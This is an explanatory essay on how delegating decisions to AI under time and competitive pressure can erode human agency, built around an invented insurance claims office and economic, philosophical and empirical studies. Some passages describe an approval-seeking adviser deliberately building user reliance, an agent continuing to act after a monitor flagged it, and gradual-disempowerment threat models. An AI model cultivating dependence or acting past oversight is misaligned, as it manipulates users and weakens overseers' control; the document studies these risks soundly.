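# How people can lose agency by delegating decisions under economic and time pressure

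## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Delegation means giving another party, human or machine, the task of making or carrying out a decision. Patients delegate to doctors, shareholders to directors, and directors to managers, and they usually benefit. Computer programs have made routine decisions for decades, and AI systems now also make decisions that call for judgement, such as which applicant to interview or which insurance claim to pay. According to an argument that goes back at least to 1960, people and organisations can lose control over their decisions by delegating them, without anyone forcing them to. Each handover saves time or money, and rivals also delegate. Human review becomes a formality, people can no longer object without losing too much, and the handovers become hard to undo.

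The delegate is the party that receives a decision. (Economists say "agent", which is easy to confuse with an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks through software tools with limited supervision.) *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a job, so it affects who must answer for the result. The paper sorts tasks by features that include how difficult or expensive it is to check the outcome and how far anyone can undo the effects, which is easy for a bad email draft but may be impossible for a deleted database.

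Agency is the effective ability of a person or group to set aims, shape outcomes and revise earlier choices. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, describes it in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) as "the capacity that lets us set and pursue every other value". Delegating does not by itself reduce agency. Someone who delegates many decisions keeps her agency as long as she can find out what the delegate is doing and change it. A person can also sign every decision herself and still have very little agency.

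The cost of delay is what an organisation loses for each unit of time a decision waits for a human, such as customers who go elsewhere. It differs from the verification cost, which is the time and money a human needs to check whether a machine's output is right. Dissent covers refusing, overruling, appealing against or leaving an arrangement in which a machine decides. This is broader than everyday usage because it includes, for example, a clerk quietly changing one machine-written letter.

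In an invented example, an insurance office handles claims for theft and water damage. Each claims handler used to decide fifteen claims a day, at about half an hour each. The insurer then bought an AI system that reads the file and drafts a decision (pay, pay in part, or refuse) and the letter to the customer. Handlers now check the drafts and sign them. Management expects sixty claims a day from each handler, which leaves seven and a half minutes per claim. The office rules still allow a handler to change or reject any draft.

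### Formal and real authority

The rules don't settle whether the handler in fact decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives in turn often approve whatever the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole explain the gap by differences in information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior keeps the right to decide.

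Their model has a superior and a delegate who can carry out one project from a list, or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one is bad enough that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The delegate finds out what the projects are worth with probability *e* and the superior with probability *E*; each can raise that probability by spending more effort. The superior gains *B* from the project she likes best. From the delegate's favourite she gains α*B* on average, where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how well the delegate's choice serves her. If she keeps the right to decide, her expected gain is

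*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B* − the cost of her own effort.

The first term covers the case in which she has investigated and chooses for herself. The second covers the case in which only the delegate has learned anything and she approves the delegate's proposal. Approving is her best choice in that case, because α*B* is better than nothing and her own guess could turn out far worse. The delegate then has real authority but no formal authority.

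The same expression gives the value of checking. When the superior investigates successfully she gets *B*, but on average she would have got *e*α*B* without investigating, so the gain is (1 − α*e*)*B*. She stops investigating once the extra effort outweighs the extra gain. In an invented example for the insurance office, the system produces a usable draft for 95 claims in 100, and those drafts are worth on average 90 per cent of the handler's own best decision. Checking is then worth 14.5 per cent of *B*. If a new version of the system raises the 90 to 99, checking is worth about 6 per cent. A sensible handler now checks less closely, although she has the same right to overrule the system as before.

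A superior with too many subordinates has little time to examine each one's proposals, so she endorses some she would otherwise have rejected. Aghion and Tirole also show that she is more likely to approve a proposal with little or no scrutiny when the decision is urgent.

A superior can still have some power when she lacks information. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the serious options would leave her worse off than doing nothing. She doesn't know which option that is, but she can withhold approval until the delegate produces evidence that rules it out, provided that she can verify the evidence. A handler would be using her formal authority in this way if she signed no refusal until the system had displayed the policy clause behind it. This depends on the evidence being easy to check. Reading a clause takes a minute, whereas judging whether a burst pipe or years of neglect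 caused the damage may take a site visit.

Aghion and Tirole's model is about human subordinates, and part of it applies poorly to software. In the model, a subordinate who is seldom overruled works harder to find good projects, so the superior gains something in exchange for lost control. A drafting program does the same work however often a handler overrules it. But the people working beside it do respond to who holds authority, which gives an employer a reason to delegate less to machines. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that can give a decision either to an employee or to an AI whose choices fit the organisation's aims better. The organisation is more likely to leave the decision with the employee when it needs the employee to put effort into understanding the options.

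The part about information carries over more directly. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to commercial AI systems and argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park adds that the vendor that trains the system limits which recommendations it will produce, and that customers can adjust the system's instructions and their workflow but cannot loosen those limits. The insurer in the example may therefore have passed some real authority over doubtful claims to a software company that has never seen any of its files. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) observes that AI systems can also gain informal authority because users believe them to be more competent, whether or not they are. This is a weaker condition than the one in the economic model, where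 the superior defers to a delegate who actually knows more.

### Five premises and a conclusion

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Where waiting is costly, each handover of a decision saves time or money. In the office, a drafted decision goes out the same afternoon and takes a quarter of the handler's former time.
2. Rivals' handovers raise the cost of holding out. A competing insurer settles simple claims within minutes and cuts its premiums, and the office's customers start to leave.
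3. The human review that remains stops deciding outcomes. The handler signs every letter but changes one draft in a hundred, and she has stopped opening the photographs.
4. Objecting becomes too costly for the people inside. A handler who rejects a draft must write a justification, misses her daily target and takes the blame if the draft turns out to have been right.
5. Handovers accumulate, and the means of reversing them decay. The office passes fraud checks and then complaints to software as well, its experienced handlers retire, and after some years nobody there can decide a difficult claim from the bare file.

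The conclusion is that people lose effective control over the decisions, although nobody forced them to give it up. In the office, this applies both to the handlers, who no longer settle claims, and to the managers, who chose the system and can no longer run the business without it.

The cost of delay and competition explain why people delegate decisions to machines. Together they produce economic pressure, where refusing is so costly that few refuse, though no one has threatened them. Neither the cost of delay nor competition takes control away by itself. An insurer could let software draft every letter and still control how it handles claims, if staff caught the bad drafts and management could change course. So the argument has to show that these two safeguards fail.

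Most organisations point to review as their safeguard. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which concerns research teams, counts human approval as substantive only when the person approving can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation. Otherwise approval may become a formality, and the person may have to answer for results they could not control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly lists what reviewers need: adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. The handler with seven and a half minutes may well be competent, but she lacks the time and therefore most of the information. Nominal review exists on paper but almost never changes the outcome. A low rate of changes does not prove that review is nominal, because good drafts would produce the same figure; the test is whether the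 handler would catch a bad draft.

Dissent could in principle make up for weak review, since one stubborn handler is enough to expose a pattern of wrong refusals. But she bears the burden of objecting, while most of the benefit goes to customers she will never meet. Differences in rank also discourage dissent. Tomašev and colleagues use the aviation term "authority gradient" for a gap in experience and standing so large that junior people do not voice their concerns. If managers regard the system as the company's best claims handler, a new employee who disagrees with it faces a similar gap.

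Reversal is the last remedy when review and dissent have both failed. It can mean reopening one wrongly refused claim, which is easy enough if somebody notices the error, or taking back the whole task. This report calls the second kind reversibility: the practical ability to take back a delegated decision at a bearable cost and in time to matter. Aghion and Tirole model a simple version, in which a delegate may start a project without asking and the superior can stop it afterwards at a cost. She does so only when the project's shortfall is larger than that cost. So as the cost of reversal rises, she will tolerate worse decisions, even if her right to intervene does not change.

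Accumulated delegation is the combined effect of many separate handovers, each reasonable by itself. It can raise this cost without anyone deciding to raise it. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux see the danger as being that no single change looks catastrophic. They recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would mean maintaining the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. The insurer would have to pay people to practise a job that the software already does, and its competitors may not do the same.

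All five premises are factual claims that can hold in one trade and fail in another. Both the premises and the loss of control are matters of degree. An office where review has become a formality but experienced staff could take over again within a week has lost less control than one whose experienced staff have left.

### Where the argument comes from

The concern about speed is the oldest part of the argument. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can be open to human criticism in theory but escape it in practice, because people may understand what it did only long after it has finished. He compared this to a driver who reacts too late to stop the car, and noted that the power to switch a machine off is of little use to someone who does not know when to use it. The idea of drifting into dependence appears in Bill Joy's *Wired*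 essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy quoted a passage, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the crimes murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt that he had to confront it. The passage supposes that machines come to do everything better than humans. People would then let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until they had "no practical choice" but to accept those decisions, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. People would not hand over power deliberately, and machines would not seize it. The five premises do not require machines to be better at everything, and can apply to a system that is merely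 cheaper and quicker than a claims handler. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to whole societies, arguing that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems.

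## When handing over a decision reduces agency, and whether pressure is coercion

Most delegation leaves people better able to get what they want. A patient with appendicitis cannot operate on herself, but she can trust a surgeon to do it. Governments hand interest rates to independent central banks because ministers are tempted to cut rates before elections. A person with a capable assistant finishes more of her own projects. Lia DiBello, a contributor to Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, argues that technology has always freed people for higher-order decisions by taking over the mundane ones. Anyone who claims that people can lose agency by delegating to machines has to explain how the bad cases differ from these.

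### Four tests for a loss

A patient who chooses an operation to relieve pain lets the surgeon decide where to cut. She will know within weeks whether the pain has gone, and she can see another doctor if she has doubts. In Britain, the Treasury sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. The governor has to write the Treasury an open letter when inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, and Parliament can change the law that made the Bank independent.

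In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe users giving an AI system an end goal and some constraints, and leaving it to work out the means. A driverless taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every turn. They add that this autonomy reduces human control, since the car must sometimes react too quickly to consult anyone.

These cases suggest four questions about any handover.

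- Can the person still set the aim? The taxi passenger can change her destination halfway.
- Can she notice a departure from it? Inflation figures appear every month. But a customer whose valid claim an insurer's software refuses may simply give up, and then nobody at the office learns of the mistake.
- Can she take the decision back? She needs the skill and time to decide for herself as well as the right to.
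- Can she go elsewhere? A rival product helps little if it runs on the same underlying model.

Being able to take the decision back can make up for being unable to go elsewhere, and the reverse. The patient cannot finish the operation herself but can choose another surgeon next time, while the British government has no second central bank but can take the decision back by changing the law. Neither option makes up for being unable to notice that something is wrong, because someone who cannot notice has no reason to use either. So a handover reduces agency if the person can no longer set the aim, can no longer notice departures from it, or can neither take the decision back nor go elsewhere. She must also have had the ability before the handover. The patient could never remove her own appendix, whereas the claims handler used to settle claims.

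People can lose agency even when they still have options. Jamais Cascio, a futurist writing in the same Pew collection, describes people who believe they are in control because they choose freely, although a system has already narrowed their choices. In his view, the loss can be minor as long as they can override the system and do something it did not suggest.

### Ulysses and the contented user

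Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He stopped his crew's ears with wax and told them to tie him to the mast, and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. He could not take the decision back while the ship passed the island, but he did not lose agency in any sense that should have worried him, because the ropes were his means of getting what he wanted. He had chosen the aim, and the crew obeyed him again once the ship was out of earshot. The tests for lost agency therefore have to cover a longer period than the episode itself. Central bank independence is a milder form of the same arrangement, since a government that could overrule the bank at any time would gain little from it.

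Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast until they were past the Sirens' island. He would have lost agency if nobody had then known how to undo the knots. A firm that discovers after some years that it cannot work without its software is closer to that situation. It wanted to make decisions quickly and became dependent on the software as a side effect.

It is harder to judge whether delegating reduces agency when the user is content. Suppose a woman lets an AI assistant choose her investments, news and holidays, likes the results, and would never want any of these decisions back. If she could take them back next week, she has lost nothing by not wanting to. One view is that she loses nothing even if she can't take them back, because an ability she would never use is worth nothing to her. Cascio imagines a whole society of people who know that machines make the important decisions and prefer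 it that way because the machines decide better.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel whenever he liked. The political theorist Steven Lukes gives a reason to distrust contentment as evidence of freedom, which is that power can shape what people want so that they report no grievance. For example, an assistant that picks a woman's news for ten years has some influence over what she is content with.

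Agency, as defined earlier, is an ability, so the woman who cannot take back control of her decisions has less of it, even if she is happy. She is not necessarily worse off overall, because people can reasonably give up some agency for better results, particularly if they know they are doing so.

### Threats, offers and rivals

According to the argument, people can lose agency without anyone forcing them. Whether that description is fair depends on what counts as force. Robert Nozick gave the most influential answer in 1969. Roughly, one person coerces another if he threatens her with some consequence in order to change what she does, and she gives way because of the threat. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) notes that the vast majority of later accounts follow Nozick's.

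A proposal is a threat if it would leave the person receiving it worse off than a baseline, the situation she could otherwise expect. A robber who demands "your money or your life" is making a threat, because the passer-by could otherwise expect to keep both. An employer who proposes wages for work is making an offer, since this adds an option and removes none. Proposing to sell something at a high price is normally an offer too. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Scott Anderson imagines owning a first edition of *On Liberty* that somebody else desperately wants. He can ask a high price for it without threatening anyone.

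Whether a proposal counts as a threat then depends on the baseline it is compared with. Nozick usually took the baseline to be the normal course of events, but he allowed for cases in which the normal course is itself wrong. In one example, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does some task. The proposal improves on the normal course, but Nozick still counted it as a threat because the owner has no right to beat the slave.

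Suppose an insurer must automate its claims processing or close, because its rivals have automated theirs and cut their premiums. On Nozick's account, nobody has coerced it. The rivals have left it worse off than last year, but they did this by offering its customers a better deal, and they proposed nothing to the insurer. A threat in the relevant sense is meant to influence what its recipient does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, and the rivals would probably prefer that this insurer not automate.

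A large broker might warn the insurer that it will send its customers elsewhere unless the insurer settles simple claims within an hour. This conditional demand is meant to change what the insurer does, and it looks like a threat if the baseline is that the broker keeps sending customers. Harry Frankfurt objected to that kind of baseline, and the teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices. The merchant's customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer. The same seems true of the broker, unless it had promised the insurer its business.

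In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that when other people's actions narrow someone's options, her choice is still voluntary if they had a right to act as they did. Rivals have a right to cut their prices, so an insurer that automates decisions to compete with them does so voluntarily. G. A. Cohen objected that this makes freedom depend on who is in the right. By the same reasoning, prison would not make a justly convicted murderer unfree.

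In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that autonomy depends on having an adequate range of options as well as on the threats a person faces. He imagined a man stuck in a pit with enough food, who can decide only when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. He also imagined a woman on a small island, hunted by a wild animal, whose every decision is about staying alive. In his view, neither is autonomous, even though no human being is threatening them.

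An insurer that must automate or close is a little like Raz's hounded woman, because it has to do whatever will keep it alive. But Raz was writing about people's lives, and a firm can close without ruining anyone's. An owner who can sell up and start another business still has adequate options, while a 58-year-old claims handler who has only ever done this work may not. On Raz's view, we therefore have to judge the options of each person in the firm separately, rather than those of the firm as a whole.

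Cohen argued that individual workers can be free to escape their class even though workers as a whole are not. He imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Whoever picks it up can open the door and leave, but the door will then shut for good behind him. As long as nobody tries, each of the ten is free to leave, because no one else is in his way, yet at least nine will stay whatever happens. In *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985), Cohen defended the claim about individuals against a critic, arguing that there were more routes out than workers trying to take them.

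Something similar could hold among insurers. Suppose enough customers will pay extra for a human decision to support one insurer in ten. Any of the ten could keep its human claims handlers and serve those customers, so none can truthfully say that it had no alternative. But the ten cannot all do this, and most customers will have machines deciding their claims. The limit on how many insurers can keep their handlers is real, and asking the managers one by one would not reveal it. Critics may still find it odd to call the ten insurers unfree as a group when they have no means of making decisions as a group.

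Defenders of markets rightly argue that a choice made under economic pressure is still a choice, since the managers compared their options and took the one they liked best. This matters for responsibility, because an insurer cannot disown a wrongly refused claim by saying that competition forced it to use the software. But the robbed passer-by also compares her options and picks one. Cohen accepted that a person who is forced to do something is free to do it, though she lacks an acceptable alternative. The defenders' argument shows that the managers acted, but not whether they will be able to act differently next year, which the four tests are meant to assess.

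Coercion can also occur with almost no loss of agency. A tax authority that fines firms for not filing through its software coerces them, but they still run their businesses much as before.

### Pressure and convenience

Whether buying something is a convenience or a response to economic pressure depends on what happens to the person who refuses. In an invented example, claims software saves an insurer £10 a claim, and the insurer makes a profit of £8 a claim without it. While no rival has the software, an insurer that refuses it forgoes an extra £10 but still makes £8, so buying it is a convenience. Once rivals have the software and have passed the whole saving on to their customers, an insurer that matches their prices without it loses £2 a claim, so it is under economic pressure to buy.

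Someone who delegates a decision for convenience is glad that the tool exists, but a firm that delegates under pressure may be right to buy the tool and still wish that neither it nor its rivals had it.

Convenience can also weaken agency, because someone who hands over a task just to save effort may stop checking the results and forget how to do the task. The largest study so far of people handing decisions to an AI system mostly covers private life, where commercial competition matters little.

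### Evidence from conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with the AI assistant Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

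Disempowerment in this sense concerns outcomes, whereas agency is an ability. For example, a person who values a threatened forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates her position and she submits it, she is disempowered on that occasion, even though she could have written her own. Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment. On this account, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered.

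Transcripts seldom show what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to that in a patient's relationship with a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes what the patient understands about her own health. It exists even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

A small AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion, so researchers did not have to read private chats. In a validation test, over 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human grader's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

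Anthropic reports in its summary that about 1 conversation in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgements, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Distorted actions are the closest category to delegation, because they include cases where users hand over decisions that involve their values. Milder potential for distorted actions was much more common, at about 1 in 47 for mild cases and 1 in 113 for moderate ones. Rates also varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

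In a typical case of distorted action, Claude wrote complete messages to a partner or relative, sometimes with instructions on when to send them, and the user appeared to send them unchanged. Users generally asked for this and seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their agency while Claude obliged. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as saying afterwards that they should have trusted their intuition. The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message may not come back to tell Claude.

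Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average where there were signs that distorted actions or value judgements had occurred. That drop is less informative than it looks, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably, so in that group at least, a good rating did not mean that the conversation had gone well.

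Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, and a change in who leaves ratings might explain some of the increase.

The study cannot show whether economic pressure influenced users. The researchers looked at single conversations and did not measure whether a user faced a deadline, an employer's target or a competitor, or what she would have lost by doing without the assistant. They studied only the consumer service, so a claims handler signing drafts in her employer's own system would not appear in the data. The low rates for business topics are therefore weak evidence about workplaces. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even though the teams' work reflects human values less faithfully, but they offer this economic mechanism as a conjecture.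 Who chose the questions also matters, since Anthropic has acknowledged that the usage analyses AI companies publish often answer the company's questions instead of those that outside researchers would ask.

### A measure of one person's loss

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) proposes a way to measure what a person loses to an adviser that can only talk. In his everyday example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows it turn by turn and could not work out the route alone. Oberman counts this as a loss even though her goals never changed, whereas Sharma and colleagues did not count the switch from navigating by the stars to satellite navigation as a loss. Her loss is small by the four tests, because she still picks the destination, would notice if she ended up in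 the wrong town, and can use another map. She has mostly lost the ability to notice when a route is slightly worse than it should be.

In Oberman's model the person follows the advice with probability ε in each round, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her power is the value she can guarantee herself, meaning the most she can secure by her own choices if the adviser says whatever is worst for her. Reliance then changes from round to round:

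next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades with disuse, and η is how strongly the latest message increases reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η.

Suppose she chooses each day between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Alone, she always does the hard task, so she can guarantee herself 1 a day. Let δ be 0, and let the adviser send two messages, each with an η of 0.1. Her ε rises from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.19, and her guarantee falls to 0.81, because on 19 days in 100 she will do whatever the adviser says. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, she still gets 1 every day, but like the contented user, she has a lower guarantee because she could not fully resist if the advice turned bad.

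Oberman also asks when an adviser rewarded for approval would build reliance on purpose, assuming that users rate an adviser more highly when they rely on it. In his example, a reliance-building message lowers immediate approval by 0.1 and raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The adviser discounts each further round by 5 per cent. If the system's memory is wiped after 15 rounds, the later gains from opening with such a message total about 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds they total about 0.102, so the adviser gains by building reliance.

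These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of any real product. The thumbs-up ratings fit the assumption that reliance wins approval, but another result from Sharma and colleagues fits it less well. For each of 360 prompts written to draw out disempowering answers, they had a preference model, which scores answers during training, pick the best of up to 32 answers. Choosing from more answers did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

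In this model, testing an adviser's influence only at launch is not enough. An adviser that users ignore on the first day passes any such test, and its influence can grow afterwards even if no single message looks harmful. Oberman shows that a fixed cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee a person can lose, and that wiping the memory often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed.

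Oberman's model omits several things that matter for delegation, some of which he lists himself. The person in it never uses the advice to form a better plan of her own, and her unaided skill never fades. Her wants never change either, so the worry that Lukes raised does not arise. She also cannot replace the adviser. A patient who does everything her surgeon recommends would have an ε of 1 and no guarantee, although in practice she can get a second opinion. Reliance in the model grows only through the adviser's messages, but a target of sixty claims a day would raise a handler's ε even if the software did nothing to encourage reliance.

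## What it costs to wait for a human

Even an insurer with no competitors could have a reason to stop its staff from checking the software's drafts. It pays wages for the checks, and customers have to wait until a handler gets to their draft. The first premise, that a handover saves money, is true only if the checks cost more than the errors they prevent.

### When a check pays for itself

A human check on a machine's decision pays when

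*q* × *d* × *L* > *t* × (*w* + *k*)

*q* is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss from an uncaught error. Their product, *qdL*, is the average loss that one check prevents. The cost of a check depends on *t*, the hours it takes, *w*, the reviewer's hourly wage, and *k*, the hourly cost of delay.

Suppose the claims software gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, and each uncaught error costs $10,000. A handler who spends half an hour on a draft catches 60 per cent of the errors, so each check prevents an average loss of $120. She earns $80 an hour and delay costs another $20 an hour, so the check costs $50. The insurer therefore gains an average of $70 a claim by keeping the check.

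Any one of three changes would make the same check a waste of money.

| Change | Loss prevented per check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $50 |
| The software's error rate falls to 0.5 per cent | $30 | $50 |
| The cost of delay rises to $200 an hour | $120 | $140 |
| Handlers catch only 20 per cent of errors | $40 | $50 |

If the software has improved, the insurer is right to drop the human check. If delay has become more expensive, perhaps because rivals now settle claims within minutes, dropping the check lets through as many errors as it would have before. If handlers are catching fewer errors, as hurried reviewers may, the insurer could try to restore their performance before dropping the check.

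The insurer may also misjudge the software's error rate. Because handlers correct 60 per cent of the bad drafts, only 0.8 per cent of the letters that reach customers are wrong. A manager who takes this as the software's error rate will calculate that a check prevents a loss of $48, slightly less than the check costs. If he then scraps the checks, 2 per cent of the letters that reach customers will be wrong. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. In his example, a machine is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70 per cent of its errors, so the finished work is right 90 per cent of the time. This makes the machine look 35 per cent more competent than it is. He concludes that organisations should base their trust in a machine on its uncorrected results.

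Azevedo's model also gives the smallest share of decisions that an organisation must review to meet a quality target. If the insurer wants 99 per cent of its letters to be right, its handlers have to check about 83 per cent of the drafts. An insurer with such a target can't drop the checks just because they cost more than they save.

### Cheaper ways to keep a human involved

The handler in the example starts on each draft immediately. If a draft waits four hours on her desk first, the delay costs $90 instead of $10, and the whole check costs $130, which is more than it saves. The insurer could then drop the check, or keep it and hire another handler to shorten the queue.

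The insurer could also ask for quicker checks of seven and a half minutes, which cost $12.50 each. If the handler still catches 45 per cent of the errors, the insurer gains $77.50 a claim, more than it gained from the half-hour check. If she catches only 20 per cent, it gains $27.50, less than from the half-hour check but more than from no check. An insurer that cares only about cost may therefore keep a hurried check for years.

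A third option is to send the letter immediately and check it afterwards. The customer no longer waits, so the check costs only $40 in wages. If finding an error late recovers half of the $10,000, the check prevents an average loss of $60. It is then worth keeping, even in an office where delay costs $200 an hour and checking beforehand would lose money. A high cost of delay can therefore be a reason to move a human check rather than remove it.

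Checking afterwards works badly when the harm is quick or permanent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An agent can keep acting during that time. Stopping it at the first flag would prevent this, but every false alarm would interrupt useful work.

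### Why faster machines make waiting more expensive

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much a faster component can speed up a whole computation. As some parts of the work get faster, the parts that stay slow take up a growing share of the total time. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to people working with machines.

If a job takes nine hours to carry out and one hour for a human to review, review takes up 10 per cent of the total time. If a machine then does the work ten times as fast, the job takes 1.9 hours and review takes up 53 per cent of it. However fast the machine becomes, the job can't take less than an hour while the review remains.

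Removing the human review saves one hour per job before and after the machine speeds up, but the organisation can get more done in that hour afterwards. In a 40-hour week, it can finish 4 jobs with review and 4.4 without it on the slow machine, so removing the review raises output by 11 per cent. On the fast machine it can finish 21 jobs with review and 44 without, so removing the review more than doubles output.

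This calculation assumes that the machine waits for each review, but it can start the next job while a human reviews the last. One reviewer can check 40 jobs a week, so she almost keeps up with a machine that finishes 44. If the machine becomes ten times faster again, it finishes about 440 jobs a week and needs eleven reviewers. Hiring them would keep humans involved, but their wages would then make up most of the cost of each job. The extra speed is also of little use without more work to do, so an insurer that receives twenty claims a week gains hardly anything from being able to process forty.

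The argument applies especially strongly to AI companies because they have more research to do than they can finish. Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law to argue that each further step in automating AI research brings a larger speed-up than the last, so companies that hold back forgo more speed at each step. They therefore expect companies to hand over the remaining human tasks to AI.

### How much time and money human oversight takes

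Figures published by Anthropic suggest that people are already the slow step. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August the company's interactive AI agents logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Pistillo and colleagues quote the same report as saying that Claude's sessions are "around 80% idly waiting for human input". According to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*, this figure covers interactive sessions.

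Those sessions would finish in a fifth of the time if agents never had to wait for a human, but Anthropic wouldn't necessarily get five times as much done. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, points out that measuring idle time by the clock makes an employee who goes home for the night look like a bottleneck. An engineer who keeps several sessions open and answers them in turn will also leave most of them waiting at any moment, even if she never stops working.

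It is also unclear whether the waiting costs much. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent uses little computing power, whereas an idle employee still draws a salary. We can therefore learn something from the 80 per cent figure about how long decisions wait, but almost nothing about *k*, the cost of each hour of waiting.

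Anthropic's estimates of reading time are better evidence that attention is scarce. An employee in marketing and communications would need 12 hours to read everything their agents produce in a week. One in legal and policy work would need 26 hours, one in finance 43, and an engineer or researcher 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. These estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Checking a difficult passage takes longer than reading it, but an engineer can often test a program without reading every line.

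The agents also do little to help people decide what to read first. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who complained that they ask for trivial and serious help with equal urgency, like someone who sounds as alarmed about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger. If employees could tell which requests were urgent, they could answer those first and let the rest wait without losing much.

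A company can also reduce waiting by letting its agents do more between human decisions. Anthropic found in 2025 that its programming tool, Claude Code, generally took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. Its engineers therefore had fewer interruptions, but also fewer natural opportunities to notice a mistake.

The management consultancy McKinsey broke down the running costs of an AI agent that handles customer service for a bank. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, reports the results in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the costs that vary with use, and computation made up 20 to 25 per cent. Removing the people would therefore save the bank at least 70 per cent of these costs, while even free computation would save no more than a quarter.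 The human share will grow if computation gets cheaper and wages do not fall.

The figures come from a small sample, one agent at one bank, and Pan expects them to differ elsewhere. They also leave out the losses that oversight prevents, so they cannot show that the bank spends too much on oversight. Pan recommends human judgement for suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients, and less of it for an agent that only assembles documents. In effect, he applies the inequality to each kind of decision separately.

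### Who delegates too much

So far, the party doing the checking has also been the one that benefits from it. In most organisations, a worker does the checking but her employer bears the loss from mistakes, so she may save herself effort at the employer's expense.

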